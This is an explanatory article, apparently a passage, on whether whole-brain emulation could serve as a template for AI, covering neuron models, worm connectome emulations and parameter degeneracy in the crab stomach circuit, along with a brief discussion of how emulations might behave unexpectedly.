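# Whole-brain emulation as a template for AI: feasibility, fidelity and unintended behaviour

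## What a brain emulation is and why it is proposed as a template for AI

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what a brain does by reproducing the physical processes inside it. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out the definitions that researchers still use. It describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, turning the scan into software, and running the software on suitable hardware. If the copy is faithful enough, it behaves essentially like the original.

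Since 2008, researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a few very small brains and built working models from the maps. Some AI safety researchers hope that an emulation of a human brain could one day serve as a template for AI. The emulated mind could do the work of an AI itself, or engineers could borrow parts of its design. Assessing this idea requires some neuroscience, because how an emulation could go wrong depends on what it includes and leaves out.

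### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Input from other cells raises or lowers the voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. If the voltage rises past a critical value, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about one millisecond that travels along an output fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that moves the receiving cell closer to firing (excitation) or further from it (inhibition). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

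A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step known as proofreading.

The map shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not the synaptic weight, which is how strongly one neuron's signal affects the other. Mineault and colleagues note that in some cases the weights appear to matter more for a brain's activity than the connections do. The size of a synapse in the images is a clue to its weight, but the relation varies a good deal and nobody has established it for most types of brain cell.

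Recordings from living animals can fill part of the gap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at the same time; the nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in a roundworm. So modellers have to adjust the missing numbers until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Several sets of numbers may match the recordings equally well, and modellers cannot determine from the recordings alone which set the animal has.

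### Three levels of neuron model

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the usual starting point, and most models of whole brains use it. It is a point neuron: it has no shape, only a voltage. In *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, the derivation treats the membrane as a simple electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

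τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

Here u is the membrane potential, du/dt is the rate at which it changes, u₀ is the resting potential to which u returns without input, I(t) is the incoming current at time t, and R is the membrane's electrical resistance. The time constant τ sets how fast the charge leaks away and equals R times the membrane's capacitance (its capacity to store charge). For a typical neuron, τ is around 10 milliseconds. To produce spikes, the model also needs a rule that records a spike and resets u to a lower value whenever u reaches a threshold θ.

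A steady current drives the voltage towards u₀ + R·I, so the neuron fires only if R·I is larger than the gap between rest and threshold. For example, if the gap is 15 millivolts, the time constant is 10 milliseconds and the cell resets to rest after each spike, an R·I of 16 millivolts makes the model neuron fire about 36 times a second. If the input is a tenth lower, at 14.4 millivolts, it never fires. In a large network, other inputs may or may not make up for an error of that size, and we can't tell which from the equation for one cell.

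Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical model in 1952, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. It describes the ion channels, pores in the membrane that let particular charged atoms through:

C · du/dt = I(t) − gNa·m³h·(u − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(u − EK) − gL·(u − EL)

C is the capacitance. The three subtracted terms are the sodium (Na), potassium (K) and general leak (L) currents. Each g is the maximum conductance of its channels, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and track how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own equation, at a rate that depends on the voltage. Together, the equations produce the spike without a hand-set threshold. A rising voltage opens the sodium gates, which raises the voltage further, until the sodium channels shut and the slower potassium gates open and bring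 it down.

The extra physics takes more computing time. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond for an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a few hundred to well over a thousand for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. It also requires more measurements, because in principle every neuron has its own mixture of channels and so its own behaviour. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes a solution based on neuron types. If cells of one type behave alike, modellers can measure a few and apply the results to the rest. Any cell that differs from its type will then have the wrong properties in the model.

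Compartmental neuron models also represent the cell's shape. The modeller divides the cell into pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and current flows between neighbouring pieces. A signal's effect therefore depends on where it arrives. Two inputs that reach the same dendrite (one of the cell's receiving branches) at the same moment can set off a local spike there, while the same inputs on separate branches might do nothing. Some models use thousands of compartments per cell, although Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that two to five are enough in many situations.

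How detailed an emulation must be is an open question. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith has reproduced various kinds of high-level behaviour with fairly simple neuron models. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), he takes this as some evidence that the brain's performance on those tasks does not depend on finer mechanisms. According to the same notes, other tasks may need more detail, and nobody is close to testing this on a whole human brain.

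### Plasticity and neuromodulation

Plasticity is the lasting change that activity causes in synapses and neurons, and learning depends on it. One widely used rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. An emulation needs both the current synaptic weights, which hold what the brain has already learned, and rules like this one, which determine what it will learn next. A frozen-weight emulation can react but cannot learn, because its synapses do not change.

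In neuromodulation, dopamine, serotonin and many other substances act as slower chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour depending on which chemicals are present. Zanichelli and colleagues report that working sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 of these substances, out of hundreds of known signals, and that most brain models still leave neuromodulation out.

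### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by imitating its low-level operations. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results as well. They also offer a strict version. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, s its input, f the rule that carries it from one moment to the next, and g the rule that turns its state into output O:

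x(t+1) = f(s, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

No brain model could meet the strict version for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something that the original might have done. Behaving differently from the original on a given occasion doesn't by itself make an emulation a bad copy, so anyone testing it has to know the range of things the original might have done.

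Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and tie it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail", so a model can be an emulation at the level of spikes and leave out everything below. They illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, so many different minds could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

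The example is an argument about information and has no experiment behind it, but the point also applies to models built from neuroscience data. A model can match every recording its builders have and still do so through the wrong internal process. The builders could detect this only by inspecting the model's internals or testing it under conditions it was not fitted to.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to build an emulation, researchers would need only a complete list of a brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. In their view, intelligence would emerge from the parts even if the researchers could not explain how. This makes the project look more feasible, but it also means that researchers could build an emulation without being able to predict what it will do.

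### How much of the brain, and in how much detail

"Whole brain" has no standard meaning, so Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. Their report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a stricter threshold of 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Both thresholds measure only coverage, so a model that included every neuron would pass even if all its connection weights were wrong.

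The report uses seven scales to grade how detailed a model is, and defines a "minimal brain emulation" as the least a model needs to count as an emulation.

| Scale | Lowest rung | Minimal brain emulation | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Accurate, complete connectome |
| Share of the brain | A small circuit | Approximately all neurons | Roughly the whole body |
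| Cell types | One | A diversity of types | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Neuron model | None specified | Point neurons or finer | Compartmental neurons |
| Timing | No concept of time, or a very coarse one | Time scale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | No requirement listed | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | No requirement listed | Interacting systems with feedback |

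The minimum does not require plasticity or neuromodulation, so an emulation made of point neurons with frozen weights could qualify even though it could never learn anything. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly separate the minimum from fidelity, which is how well the model's predictions match the biological brain. They also grade behaviour on separate scales, which run from simple reactions to correct behaviour in situations unlike any the model was built on, and from learning over seconds to learning over years.

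Other definitions are stricter. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models that also have compartmental neurons, full plasticity, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* proposes a similar list of necessary parts and adds that no existing model has all of them.

These lists rest on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that the brain's large-scale behaviour does not depend on details below some level. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but a model of turbulent fluid has to include small eddies because they change the large flow. If the brain resembles the laser at some level between atoms and whole regions, a model at that level can be an emulation. Otherwise, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. The evidence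 in 2008 did not settle the question, since experimenters had shown that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes sway an animal's decision. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the possible detail into eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions, and informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop. Most expected success somewhere between spiking networks (level 4) and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each compartment (level 6). This was an informed guess, and Zanichelli and colleagues still say that only experiment can answer the question.

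### Why anyone wants this for AI

People have proposed brain emulation for medicine, for basic science and as a route to personal survival. It is also proposed as a template for AI because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they mostly manage to live together. An AI that ran on a copy of a human brain might inherit human values and ways of making decisions, and people have long experience of dealing with minds of that kind. Mineault and colleagues add that any failures might at least be human-like. But they warn that a pure replica can show unintended behaviour if its makers capture physical details incorrectly or expose it to different inputs, and that a naive copy would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths.

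### Three sources of unintended behaviour

That warning covers three different problems, and they call for different remedies.

A copying error is a difference between the model and the brain. The software may have joined two axons that never touched, or the modeller may have guessed a weight badly, omitted a neuromodulator or chosen the wrong learning rule. In the notation above, the model has the wrong f or starts from the wrong x. Given the same input, its behaviour differs from the original's by more than noise can explain. Better measurement corrects these errors, and researchers can look for them with perturbation tests, switching neurons on or off in both the animal and the model and comparing the results.

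Unfamiliar inputs can cause trouble even in a perfect copy of a brain. An emulated person might have a crude virtual body or none, might run much faster than the people around them, and might be able to edit their own mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a critical essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Mineault and colleagues illustrate the danger with identical twins, whose lives can go very differently. The comparison is loose because twins share their genes but not their brain wiring, so physical differences as well as experience make their lives diverge. A harder problem is that no one has observed the original brain in such conditions, so if the emulation behaves strangely, its makers can't easily tell whether it is reacting as the original would or the copy is defective.

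An accurate emulation in a familiar environment can still behave badly, because it copies the original brain's faults. Mineault and colleagues list war, bias, favouritism towards one's own group and susceptibility to manipulation among the things human brains already produce. An emulation of a person with a violent temper should have a violent temper, and a more accurate scan would only reproduce it more exactly. To remove the fault, the makers would have to change the design, and they could then no longer predict the emulation's behaviour from the original's.

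In practice the problems overlap. Two sets of weights that reproduce the same recordings may produce different outputs once the inputs change, so a copying error can go undetected in every test the developers thought to run and appear only when the emulation receives unfamiliar input.

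## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram without a complete emulation

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers have had much of its connectome, or wiring diagram, since 1986. They can also recognise each neuron from one worm to the next, so they can combine measurements from many animals. If a wiring diagram were enough to emulate a nervous system, the worm's should have been the first emulated. But *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody can yet simulate the whole nervous system of any animal, including the worm.

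Their main reason is that the wiring diagram lacks synaptic weights, signal timing and the cells' electrical properties. They quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote in 2013 that without this information one could not work out the dynamics of even two neurons from the wiring diagram.

Most of the worm's neurons do not fire millisecond spikes, so the integrate-and-fire model suits them poorly. Some neurons handle separate signals in separate parts of the cell, which a point neuron cannot do. The wiring also varies somewhat from worm to worm, although every worm has the same set of neurons.

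### OpenWorm

OpenWorm is an international open-science project to simulate the worm in software. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe its aim in *OpenWorm* as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built a modular simulation engine so that researchers could update one part of the model when new data arrived and keep the rest. The engine combined models of neurons with a fluid-dynamics simulation of the worm's soft body.

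By 2018 the project had joined its body model, Sibernetic, to c302, a framework for building networks of neurons. *OpenWorm*, the project's overview from that year, explains that Sibernetic lets the virtual worm interact with a surrounding fluid or gel. The developers wanted biologists to use the platform for experiments that are hard to do in a living animal, such as removing chosen parts of the nervous system and watching what changes.

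The model represented the worm's body better than its nervous system. Haspel and colleagues credit OpenWorm with using fairly solid knowledge of the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, and with starting a list of the ion channels in each neuron. But they judge that a lack of data limited the project throughout. The developers had very little data on how the neurons affect one another, and they could not infer it from the worm's movements, because many different sets of neuron properties produce the same behaviour.

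### BAAIWorm and the loop through the body

In December 2024, Lei Ma's group at Peking University published a newer integrated model, BAAIWorm, in *Nature Computational Science*. The paper is about the interactions between the worm's brain, body and environment, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's announcement, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*.

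A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, describes how a model of this kind works. The simulated brain is based on the connectome and physiological measurements, and reproduces the neurons' shapes, their connections and how signals pass between them. Neural activity contracts virtual muscles, which move a soft body, and a model of the surroundings supplies sensory input. The model runs in a closed loop, in which what the worm senses affects how it moves, and this changes what it senses next.

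The review suggests that such a model could replace some experiments on living worms and serve as a pattern for small, robust artificial networks. A robot controller only needs a network that works, but a model that replaces an experiment must respond as the worm would to a manipulation nobody has tried. Realistic movement is weak evidence that it will, because the body's mechanics can produce some of that movement, and training can find connection strengths that produce the right movement through a different mechanism from the worm's. For example, researchers have trained a simulated fly to walk with the worm's connectome as its brain.

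Some worm models have no body, so their builders judge behaviour from neural activity alone. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* (2023) starts from a model with 302 compartmental neurons and 6,702 synapses. To test forward crawling, the researchers stimulated touch-sensitive neurons and related interneurons (cells that connect other neurons). They counted the worm as crawling if most of the neurons associated with crawling became active. They also repeated the test after removing particular interneurons, which is harder to pass because the result also depends on how the model responds to damage. Even so, a model could pass these tests with the right neurons becoming active at the wrong time.

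### Stimulating neurons one at a time

A more direct test is to switch on a neuron in a living worm and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this across the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons can be switched on with purple light and contain a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside the cell, a sign of activity. *TWISP* (2024) explains that they needed a special strain because the usual combinations of tools for activating and recording neurons are poorly suited to work on a whole nervous system.

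Randi and colleagues recorded 113 immobilised but awake worms for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light and recorded the others. The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, or 66% of the possible pairs.

In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test, and the researchers called these pairs functionally connected. They used a separate test to identify pairs that they were confident had no meaningful response. Many pairs passed neither test, so the true number of functional connections is probably higher than 1,310.

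Neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the network, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no meaningful response.

The connectome could still be a good guide despite that mismatch, because a signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, and signals on different routes can add up or cancel out. So Randi and colleagues built a model that included every route. They took the connection weights from the connectome, used gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit, and made common assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each model neuron and compared the responses with those of the real worms.

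The match was poor. The model's R² was below zero, on a measure where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model could not predict how large a given pair's response would be.

The researchers then adjusted the weights and signs of the connections to fit the measurements, without adding any connections absent from the connectome. The match improved but was still poor. This is a bad sign for emulation, because adjusting the weights is the usual way to fix a model that disagrees with recordings. However, the fit relied on simplifying assumptions, and a better fitting method might have improved the match further.

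### Signals outside the synapses

Some of the gap comes from signals that do not use synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, from packets called dense-core vesicles. The molecules drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron that has a matching receptor. An electron microscope image of the wiring does not show which cells communicate this way.

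To measure the effect, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein involved in releasing these packets. A smaller share of neuron pairs was functionally connected in the mutants. The wiring-based model also matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, though still poorly. Signalling outside synapses therefore explains some of the disagreement, but much of it remains unexplained.

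The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When the researchers stimulated it, three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) responded strongly, although, based on the wiring, they should not have. In the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms.

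A search found 53 other pairs that were connected in normal worms but clearly unconnected in the mutants. The true number is probably larger, because the search missed any pair that also communicates through synapses. Signals in these 53 pairs travelled about as fast as in functional connections generally. The peptides triggered activity directly, sometimes in less than a second, although modellers often treat them as a slow influence on how readily neurons respond.

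Peptides can reverse the expected sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through the neurotransmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because of peptide signalling. A modeller who relied on the synapse's chemistry would infer the wrong sign.

The atlas also has limits. The added genes slowed the worms to an average crawling speed of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their neurons may not signal normally either. The researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time and did not test how several inputs combine. The same stimulation did not always produce a response, and in some cases the response changed sign, presumably because the worms differed or were in different internal states.

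### Predicting activity from measurements and from wiring

Randi and colleagues also checked whether their measurements could predict what the worm's neurons do without stimulation. For each response they calculated a kernel, a function k that describes how activity a(t) in the stimulated neuron turns into activity b(t) in the responding one:

b(t) = ∫ k(s) · a(t − s) ds

Here s is the delay, and k(s) is the effect that activity has after that delay. The kernel therefore contains the sign, strength and timing of the effect, which the connectome lacks, and it includes the effects of peptide signals.

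*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, a 2022 preprint by Randi, Sharma and colleagues, compares three methods of predicting which neurons would be active together in resting worms. Raw synapse counts did badly, the model based on wiring did somewhat better, and the kernels did best. The kernels worked especially well when the researchers drove activity from six neurons, which they had picked because they gave the best match. That selection makes the result look better, but the kernels also predicted better than the wiring did when every neuron was driven.

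Other groups have combined the connectome with recordings of neural activity. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (2024) describes a model that predicts each neuron's activity from the earlier activity of the neurons that have synapses onto it. The model takes these connections from the connectome and estimates their effects from whole-brain recordings. When the researchers stimulated neurons in the model, the outcome depended on the initial activity of the rest of the network. This is a step towards reproducing the variability of real worms. But a model that takes input only from synaptic partners cannot directly represent peptide signals between unconnected cells, such as those from RID.

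In December 2025, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* applied a similar test to a core set of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the resulting map of responses with the atlas. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state in which the forward neurons were more active than the reversal neurons, and other researchers have also found that the worm's network favours forward movement. The comparison with the atlas is loose because the model's responses are steady levels under continuous stimulation, whereas the living worms received pulses of half a second or less. Such a test can show whether a connection has the right sign, but it reveals little about timing and covers only a small part of the nervous system.

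OpenWorm has also adopted the atlas as the primary data for one tier of its validation tests, according to the *Master Reference List* in its design documents. The list also includes newer data on the neurotransmitter used at each synapse and a map of the worm's peptide signalling. The project will be able to check its simulated neurons against measured responses, which did not exist on this scale when it began.

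### A plan to measure the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues propose to collect the missing data systematically by measuring an input-output function for every neuron and muscle cell. This function is a rule that gives the cell's output for any input. They compare the worm with a microprocessor, which an engineer can simulate from a parts list, a wiring diagram and such a rule for each transistor. For the worm, researchers have only the parts list and the wiring diagram. Because a neuron's response also depends on the animal's state, the function has to include that state.

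To show that one neuron affects another, researchers have to stimulate the first and record the second, because two neurons that are active together may both be responding to a third. Haspel and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of 100 neurons whose true connections they knew. Longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, but stimulating neurons during the recording improved them greatly. The simulated network was linear, meaning that the effects of its inputs added up. Real neurons are more complicated, so the advantage of stimulation may differ in a worm.

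The experiment would run largely automatically. Narrow channels would carry paralysed worms to a microscope ten at a time. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so a typical worm would have about two such neurons, and the combination would vary randomly from worm to worm. A flash of light would activate only those neurons while the microscope recorded activity across the whole nervous system. Afterwards, the researchers would preserve some worms and map their wiring and key molecules, which would give them data on structure and function from the same animals.

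The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 pairs in which one neuron might affect another. Haspel and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that the project needs about 900,000 seconds of recording, for instance 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They convert this to 250 days, but 900,000 seconds is 250 hours. That is only about three times the recording time behind the signal propagation atlas, which was at most 75 hours. They also estimate that a single setup could process about 50,000 worms a year.

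Measuring every pair of neurons would still leave larger combinations untested. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose three neurons out of 302, and the number grows quickly for larger groups. Researchers would have to test a sample of combinations and rely on a fitted model, probably a deep neural network, to predict the rest. The emulation could be wrong about combinations that nobody had tested.

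The proposal includes a demanding test of success. A group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, each slightly different, should react to any stimulation as a group of real worms would, with as much variation between individuals. They should also crawl, feed, lay eggs and mate in the right circumstances. The minimum goals leave out learning because it takes longer than the few-minute recordings that researchers can make in large numbers. A model that met only those goals could be a frozen-weight emulation, although Haspel and colleagues eventually want to include plasticity.

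Boyden and Kording, who helped write the proposal, made the case again two years later in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), calling for researchers to apply the new tools to entire brains, starting with *C. elegans*. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues likewise wrote that current methods make it possible to propose systematically reverse-engineering small nervous systems. The atlas is the closest thing to a start on this work, but it covers only the head and, in the view of Haspel and colleagues, gives only average, linear effects between neurons.

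### How missing detail could mislead a model

The worm shows why adjusting the existing parts of a model cannot always make up for a missing mechanism. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C through a peptide, but the model contains only a weak wired route from A through B to C. Fitting the model to recordings of A and C would strengthen the route through B until C responded correctly, so those recordings would not reveal the error. If an experimenter then silenced B, the real C would still respond to A, but the model's C would not.

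Nobody knows how many errors of this kind the present worm models contain. Perturbation tests could find them, and are practical in the worm because it has so few neurons. Haspel and colleagues consider the same approach infeasible for the human cortex, where a single neuron has around 10,000 inputs. They hope instead to learn from the worm the rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from a connectome that also records key molecules, and then to apply them to larger brains. But some of these rules may not carry over. Peptides spread by diffusion, which works well over a fraction of a millimetre, and Randi and colleagues caution that such signals may be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal's much larger brain.

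## The crab's stomach circuit: models that agree until conditions change

The worm models went wrong partly because they left out mechanisms the animal uses. A model can also include every relevant mechanism but have the wrong parameter values, and its behaviour may not reveal the error until conditions change. Much of the evidence for this comes from a circuit that moves the stomach in crabs and lobsters.

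The circuit consists of 13 neurons in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells. It generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. A pacemaker group fires first and silences the others through inhibition. When it stops, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron recovers and fires, followed by the pyloric (PY) neurons. The cycle repeats every second or two. Researchers know the wiring well, and the rhythm continues after they move the ganglion to a dish, so they can put the same circuit from many animals through the same stress and compare the results.

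### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely this circuit's properties must be set for it to work. They modeled each of the three groups as a single neuron with eight kinds of membrane current. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron. The versions had different maximum conductances, but each behaved like the real cell in isolation.

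Seven synapses connected the model neurons. Four had five possible strengths and three had six, ranging from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance). At 100 nanosiemens, a synapse almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage. The researchers simulated every combination of model neurons and synapse strengths, for a total of 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 4 million of these, or 20%, fired in the right order. The researchers then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

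The successful circuits differed greatly in their parts. They included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Even among circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the full range.

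The model left out the neurons' shapes and two cell types, but other work supports the same conclusion. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used a different model of the circuit and selected versions with similar timing. Among these versions, seven of the 15 parameters still covered more than 94% of their permitted range. Marder (2018), in *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, reports a two- to sixfold variation among real animals in many of the properties that matter to the circuit's activity.

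Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when very different sets of parameters produce equivalent behaviour. The parameters still matter, since almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed the strict test. Prinz and colleagues also found circuits with identical synapses that produced very different rhythms because their neurons had different properties. So even a connectome with every synaptic weight correct would not be enough to predict this circuit's rhythm.

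### A worked example with two neurons

Two leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are enough to show how degeneracy can hide an error. Under a steady current I, the voltage of a neuron that starts at rest has risen by RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)) after time t. If the neuron resets to rest after each spike, setting this rise equal to V, the gap between rest and threshold, gives the interval between spikes:

T = τ ln(RI/(RI − V))

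The formula applies when RI is greater than V. It assumes no refractory period, the short pause after a spike when a real neuron can't fire again. Let V be 15 millivolts for both neurons. Neuron A has a resistance of 10 megaohms and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Neuron B has a resistance of 20 megaohms and a time constant of 59 milliseconds.

With an input of 2 nanoamps, RI is 20 millivolts for A and 40 millivolts for B. The interval is 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 milliseconds for A and 59 × ln 1.6 = 27.7 milliseconds for B, so the neurons fire at the same rate. At other inputs they do not:

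| Input current | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanoamp | Silent | About 12 spikes a second |
| 2 nanoamps | About 36 spikes a second | About 36 spikes a second |
| 4 nanoamps | About 106 spikes a second | About 82 spikes a second |

B needs less current to reach threshold because its resistance is higher, but its longer time constant makes it respond more slowly. At 2 nanoamps these two differences cancel out. At 1 nanoamp, A's voltage levels off 10 millivolts above rest, which is below the threshold. At 4 nanoamps, both neurons reach the threshold, but B takes longer because of its slower response.

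Suppose an animal has neuron A and a modeller has used neuron B. Every test at 2 nanoamps will show a perfect match. If the input then halves, the animal's neuron stops firing while the model's keeps sending signals to all the cells it connects to.

More recordings at 2 nanoamps would not help, because one firing rate cannot determine two unknowns. For example, a resistance of 15 megaohms and a time constant of 40 milliseconds would also fit. Adding a recording at 4 nanoamps would determine both. The ratio of the intervals at 2 and 4 nanoamps depends only on the resistance, since the time constant cancels. This ratio is 2.95 for A and 2.26 for B, so the modeller could use it to work out the resistance and then the time constant. This works because the example has no noise and only two unknowns, while the three-neuron stomach model has 31 conductances.

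### What happens when the circuit warms up

Crabs are cold-blooded, so their neurons have to work at the temperature of the sea. *Cancer borealis*, the crab in these experiments, lives through daily swings between about 8 and 24°C. Heat affects all ion channels, but by different amounts. Researchers describe each effect by its Q10, the factor by which a conductance or rate grows when the temperature rises by 10 degrees:

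r(T) = r_ref · Q10^((T − T_ref)/10)

Here r_ref is the value at a reference temperature T_ref. From 11 to 31°C, a conductance with a Q10 of 1.5 increases 2.25-fold, while a channel's opening rate with a Q10 of 3 increases ninefold. Currents that balance at 11°C may therefore not balance at 31°C.

In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) studied the pacemaker groups of 14 crabs. They used a drug to block most of the input from the rest of the circuit and raised the temperature from 11 to 31°C in steps of four degrees. Up to 19°C, the variation in rhythm between animals did not change significantly. At higher temperatures, three pacemakers kept speeding up all the way to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped.

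The pacemakers also stopped in different ways. In some, the oscillation shrank gradually while its frequency kept rising. Others went abruptly from full strength to silence, and one switched back and forth between full-strength oscillation and silence at a constant temperature. The rhythms recovered when the researchers cooled the cells.

To explain the results, Rinberg and colleagues built a simple model neuron with one inward, one outward and one leak current. When everything in the model had the same Q10, heat made it run faster but never stopped it. When the Q10 values differed, it could fail in either of the two ways, depending on its conductances at 11°C. They then made 15 versions by randomly changing each conductance by up to 7.5%. These behaved similarly at 11°C but diverged widely as they warmed up. Measurement errors of a few per cent could therefore go unnoticed at one temperature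 and have a large effect at another.

The researchers had not measured the conductances of the 14 pacemakers, so the link between hidden differences and different failures comes from the model. A more direct test is to build circuits whose mechanism is known. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, researchers connected pairs of living neurons through computer-controlled artificial synapses. They could choose whether the neurons took turns because the inhibited one escaped or because the active one released it. When they warmed the circuits from 10 to 20°C, the two mechanisms were not equally robust.

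*In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* describes intact crabs warmed from 11 to 28°C. Their heart rhythms became irregular at different temperatures, so the variation is not only a side effect of removing the ganglion.

An animal's history can also leave differences that a recording under normal conditions will miss. According to *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, the sea where the researchers' crabs lived was 6 to 8 degrees warmer than usual in the winter of 2011–2012. The circuits of these crabs produced a normal rhythm when cool, but the rhythm continued up to 36–37°C, much higher than the researchers had seen in earlier years.

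### Acidity, neuromodulators and combined changes

Changes in acidity produced a similar pattern. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) exposed 15 stomach circuits to fluids from pH 5.5 (acidic) to pH 10.4 (alkaline), starting from a normal 7.8. The rhythm generally survived from 6.1 to 8.8. At the extremes, some circuits kept a strong rhythm and others became weak or silent. The researchers think the circuits differed probably because the animals reach similar rhythms through different conductances.

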